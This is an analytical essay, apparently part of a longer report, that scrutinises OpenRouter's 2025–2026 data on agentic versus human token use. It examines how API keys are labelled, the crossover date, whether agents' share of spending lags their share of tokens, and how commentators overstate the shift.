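Aubakirova and colleagues also write that the median request is now "part of a structured, agent-like loop". Taken literally, this means more than half of requests come from such loops. Token shares cannot establish that, because programming could account for half of the tokens with only about 15% of the requests. Lambert's objection to the reasoning figure also applies here.

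The share of requests that end in a tool call is a more direct measure of the claimed shift from chat. Clark put it at well over 25% for Anthropic's models in late 2025. This share understates agent traffic because an agent's run normally ends with a reply that is not a tool call. If 25% of requests end in a tool call, agent runs account for 50% of requests when each run has one tool call, and about 26% when each has 20.

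So the claim was borderline at best for Anthropic's models, which programmers use heavily, and the study has no such count for the whole platform. By spring 2026, Anthropic's tool-call rate was about 46%. If those calls came in runs of five, 55% of its requests would be in loops, so the claim may have become true of Anthropic's traffic a few months after the study made it.

### How OpenRouter labels keys

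In 2026 OpenRouter published a more direct measure of agent use, based on API keys, the account credentials that applications send with their requests. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, writes in the company's newsletter that OpenRouter labels every key each month as agentic, human or mixed. It uses signals such as how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) that OpenRouter uses seven signals and combines them into a weighted score.

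A coding agent that makes forty tool calls in ten minutes is easy to distinguish from a person who asks a question, reads the answer and asks a second question two minutes later. If a startup uses one key for both a customer chatbot and a nightly research agent, the key's traffic would probably be mixed.

The label applies to everything sent with the key that month, so if a developer's key is labeled agentic, the developer's ordinary questions count as agentic tokens too. The human label may be just as imprecise. A script that sorts a million emails, one request each, runs without anyone typing, but it has no tool calls or long conversations, so it could be labeled human, depending on how much weight OpenRouter gives to speed. A popular chat application could be mislabeled as agentic if it sends thousands of people's messages through one key in quick succession.

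OpenRouter has not published the weights or an error rate, so outsiders can't repeat the classification or check how many keys would change class under slightly different weights. 凤凰网 describes the result as an estimate whose direction cannot be wrong. That seems fair for a fivefold or sevenfold gap, but less so for the exact day two nearly equal lines crossed.

### From 8% to 76%

EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Both percentages are second-hand and probably come from the October summary on OpenRouter's data page. That summary covers agentic traffic, and its title matches EconoTimes' report that total tokens rose 37% from September.

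According to Walker, agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on 6 February 2026. Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) dates the crossover to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an agentic share of only 8% in October of that year. Walker's date may not be exact either, because OpenRouter assigns the labels by the month.

By 10 August agentic keys were using 7.3 trillion tokens and human keys 1.4 trillion, a ratio of 5.2. Agentic use had grown about 14-fold since the crossover and human use 2.8-fold. These token figures are almost certainly daily totals, although *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks*, a critical newsletter post, calls them weekly. A combined 8.7 trillion tokens a week would be under 40 trillion a month, while OpenRouter's home page advertised more than 300 trillion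 a month at about that time. The ratio of agentic to human use reached about 7 in the last week of September.

The two October percentages are comparable if OpenRouter used the same signals and weights for both months. They are harder to compare with the 2025 study, which looked at features of single requests, while the labels describe the behavior of whole keys. Programming accounted for about half of all tokens by late November 2025. If the share from agentic keys was still near 8%, most programming tokens must have come from human or mixed keys. Many of those keys may have belonged to developers who read each change before typing the next instruction. Such work involves long prompts and tool calls, so Aubakirova and colleagues could reasonably call it agentic.

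Even so, the 8% fits badly with "the new default". Less than two months before the study came out, 92% of tokens came from keys that, by OpenRouter's later labels, did not behave mainly like agents. The study's "soon enough" prediction was much more accurate. Agentic keys overtook human keys about two months after publication and went on to account for a large majority of all tokens.

It is still unclear whether agentic keys also send most of the requests. They account for 76% of the tokens, so they send more than half of the requests only if their average request is less than about 3.2 times as long as that of other keys. If it is four times as long, they send 44%. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones in 2025, so the difference could easily be that large.

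### What might inflate the ratio

The ratio of 7 between agentic and human tokens leaves out mixed keys. Agentic keys had 76% of tokens in October. If the ratio still held then, human keys had about 11% and mixed keys about 13%. Counting all mixed traffic as human would lower the ratio to 3.2, and counting it all as agentic would raise it to about 8. Agents are well ahead either way, but the labels are not precise enough to support "seven times". The charts of user types also exclude resellers, and it is unclear whether the October percentages do.

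Traffic may also depend too much on one application. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* reports that Hermes Agent, an autonomous agent from Nous Research, used 1.5 trillion tokens in one week, nearly as much as the other 49 applications tracked combined. The post puts this at about 20% of agent traffic, treating 7.3 trillion tokens as the weekly total. If 7.3 trillion was the daily total, agents used about 51 trillion a week, and Hermes Agent accounted for only 3%. If the Hermes figure was also daily, the 20% would be right, and the August ratio without Hermes Agent would still be 4.2.

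One application matters more for the trend in agent traffic than for its level. A program that became popular in early 2026 could explain much of the growth around the crossover, and its users might leave as quickly as they came. But an application can have thousands of separate users, unlike the single account behind the spike in tool calls in May 2025, and each of them chose to use an agent even if they all chose the same one.

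Another objection in the post is that August is a holiday month, when people type less. The higher ratio in late September suggests that holidays explain at most a small part of the gap.

The ratio is still a valid count of traffic despite the complaint that agents waste tokens, for example by endlessly retrying a failed step, because those tokens do come from agents. But the waste is a reason not to treat a 14-fold rise in tokens as a 14-fold rise in work.

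### Seven times the tokens, perhaps 1.5 times the spending

Agents' repeated prompt text is cheap, while output tokens, the most expensive kind, make up a far larger share of human traffic than of agent traffic. Walker doesn't give an exact split of human prompt tokens between new and cached text, so the calculation below assumes that 55% of human tokens were new prompt text and 33% were cached prompt text. It uses the Claude Sonnet 5 prices from Walker's caching example.

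| Type of key | Cached prompt | New prompt | Output | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 87% | 12% | 1% | $0.51 |
| Human (55% and 33% assumed) | 33% | 55% | 12% | $2.37 |

A human token then costs about 4.6 times as much as an agentic one on average. Agentic traffic therefore costs only about 1.5 times as much in total as human traffic, despite using seven times as many tokens. The assumed split makes little difference to that ratio, which would be 1.6 with 50% new prompt text and 1.2 with no cached human text.

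The assumption that everyone pays the same prices matters more. People who chat with invented characters on cheap open models pay less per token than in the example, which would make agents' share of spending larger. Passing routine steps to small models would make agents' share smaller.

*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* puts the August ratio at about 2. Pricing 70% of agentic tokens at a tenth of the normal rate and the rest at full price, then multiplying by 5.2, gives the same result. That method ignores the caching of human prompts and the higher price of output. The 70% is also the wrong figure for calculating a bill. According to 凤凰网, it is an average per request, in which short requests count as much as long ones, while a16z's figure of over 85% is the cached share of all agentic tokens. At 85%, with 1% output and the same human split, the August ratio would be about 1.2.

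Agents probably overtook humans in spending well after they overtook them in tokens. In January, only about 60% of agentic tokens were cached. If output was also 1% of agentic tokens then, a million of them would have cost about $1.00 at the same prices. On the day the token counts were equal, agents would have been spending less than half as much as humans.

Across the platform as a whole, token use has also grown much faster than spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of 5 January with the week of 16 November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold, because the average price per token fell by 83%. Caching must account for part of that fall, but cheaper models would also lower the average. In the latest four-week comparison, tokens grew 39% while spending hardly grew.

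### How commentators read the shift

Walker titled his account of the crossover "Agents now run the show" and expects the gap to widen. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the decisive change was that people began letting agents run on their own for long periods. Clark's explanation is similar. According to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, which draws on his talk, companies spent two years getting modest results from chat, and then within a few months agents started to finish the tasks people gave them. Both explanations are plausible, but token counts can't show whether agents are running for longer or just more often.

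The a16z newsletter writer Moses Sternstein emphasizes how differently agents use tokens. According to PPC Land's summary of the August newsletter, he links agents' growing stores of cached text to demand for memory chips and cautions that the technology is at a very early stage. His claim is narrower than the one a16z's researchers made eight months earlier, and the data supports it better.

In *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, Buteau takes the 2025 study as a sign that applications now have to give models much more context before the models answer. "Workflow" is a useful word because it covers both a fixed sequence of steps and an agent that chooses its own, and long prompts are consistent with either.

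Other accounts claim more than the figures show. In *AI agents use five times more tokens than humans, OpenRouter data shows*, Rijo (2026) writes that agents use nearly five times as many tokens "per task". But the ratio compares all tokens from agentic keys with all tokens from human keys, and OpenRouter does not count tasks. 凤凰网 suggests in a heading that one agent task equals a hundred chats, but gives no measurement. If that were true, the August ratio of 5.2 would mean about 19 chats for every agent task.

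Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure the shift in tokens, tasks or users. Data center planners need to know where tokens come from, and on OpenRouter most now come from agents. To learn what people do with AI, it makes more sense to count tasks or users, and a ratio of 19 chats to each agent task would mean that chat is still by far the most common use.

### Did chat shrink?

Human tokens rose 2.8-fold between February and August 2026, from about 0.5 trillion to 1.4 trillion a day, but their share of agentic and human tokens combined fell from half to 16%. If the ratio of 7 held through October, human keys used about 2.8 trillion tokens a day that month, twice as many as in August.

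The 2.8-fold increase is in tokens, and conversations may not have grown by the same factor, because longer documents, longer chat histories and more verbose models also raise token counts. However, some chat may be counted as agentic traffic. When a developer who used to ask questions sets up an agent on the same key, OpenRouter moves the whole key to the agentic class, including any questions the developer still asks.

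Agentic traffic seems to have replaced other traffic during the winter, before the crossover, and mostly added to it from February onwards. OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, and the October 2026 figures imply about the same for January. If agentic keys still had roughly 8% of traffic in November, all other keys used about 0.9 trillion a day. By 6 February, agentic keys alone used 0.51 trillion. Unless total traffic jumped in the first days of February, the other keys were by then using less than in November. Some people may have stopped chatting, but it seems more likely that many programmers let their assistants run for longer, which moved their keys into the agentic class.

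Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives some support to the idthat agent runs are getting longer. It measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Agentic traffic can grow sharply even if the typical run stays short, because an agent resends its history at each step and a small number of very long runs can therefore add a great many tokens. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined on its public API. This suggests that the concentration in programming is not unique to OpenRouter, although coding tools are also a large part of Anthropic's business.

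ChatGPT data is a better measure of chat use than OpenRouter's sample, which is small, weighted towards developers and excludes ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study from OpenAI, found that messages on its consumer plans rose from about 450 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. Chat was therefore growing quickly on ChatGPT during the same months that developers on OpenRouter were taking up reasoning models, coding assistants and agents. The ChatGPT data stops well before February 2026, so it cannot show whether chat slowed once agents had overtaken human users on OpenRouter.
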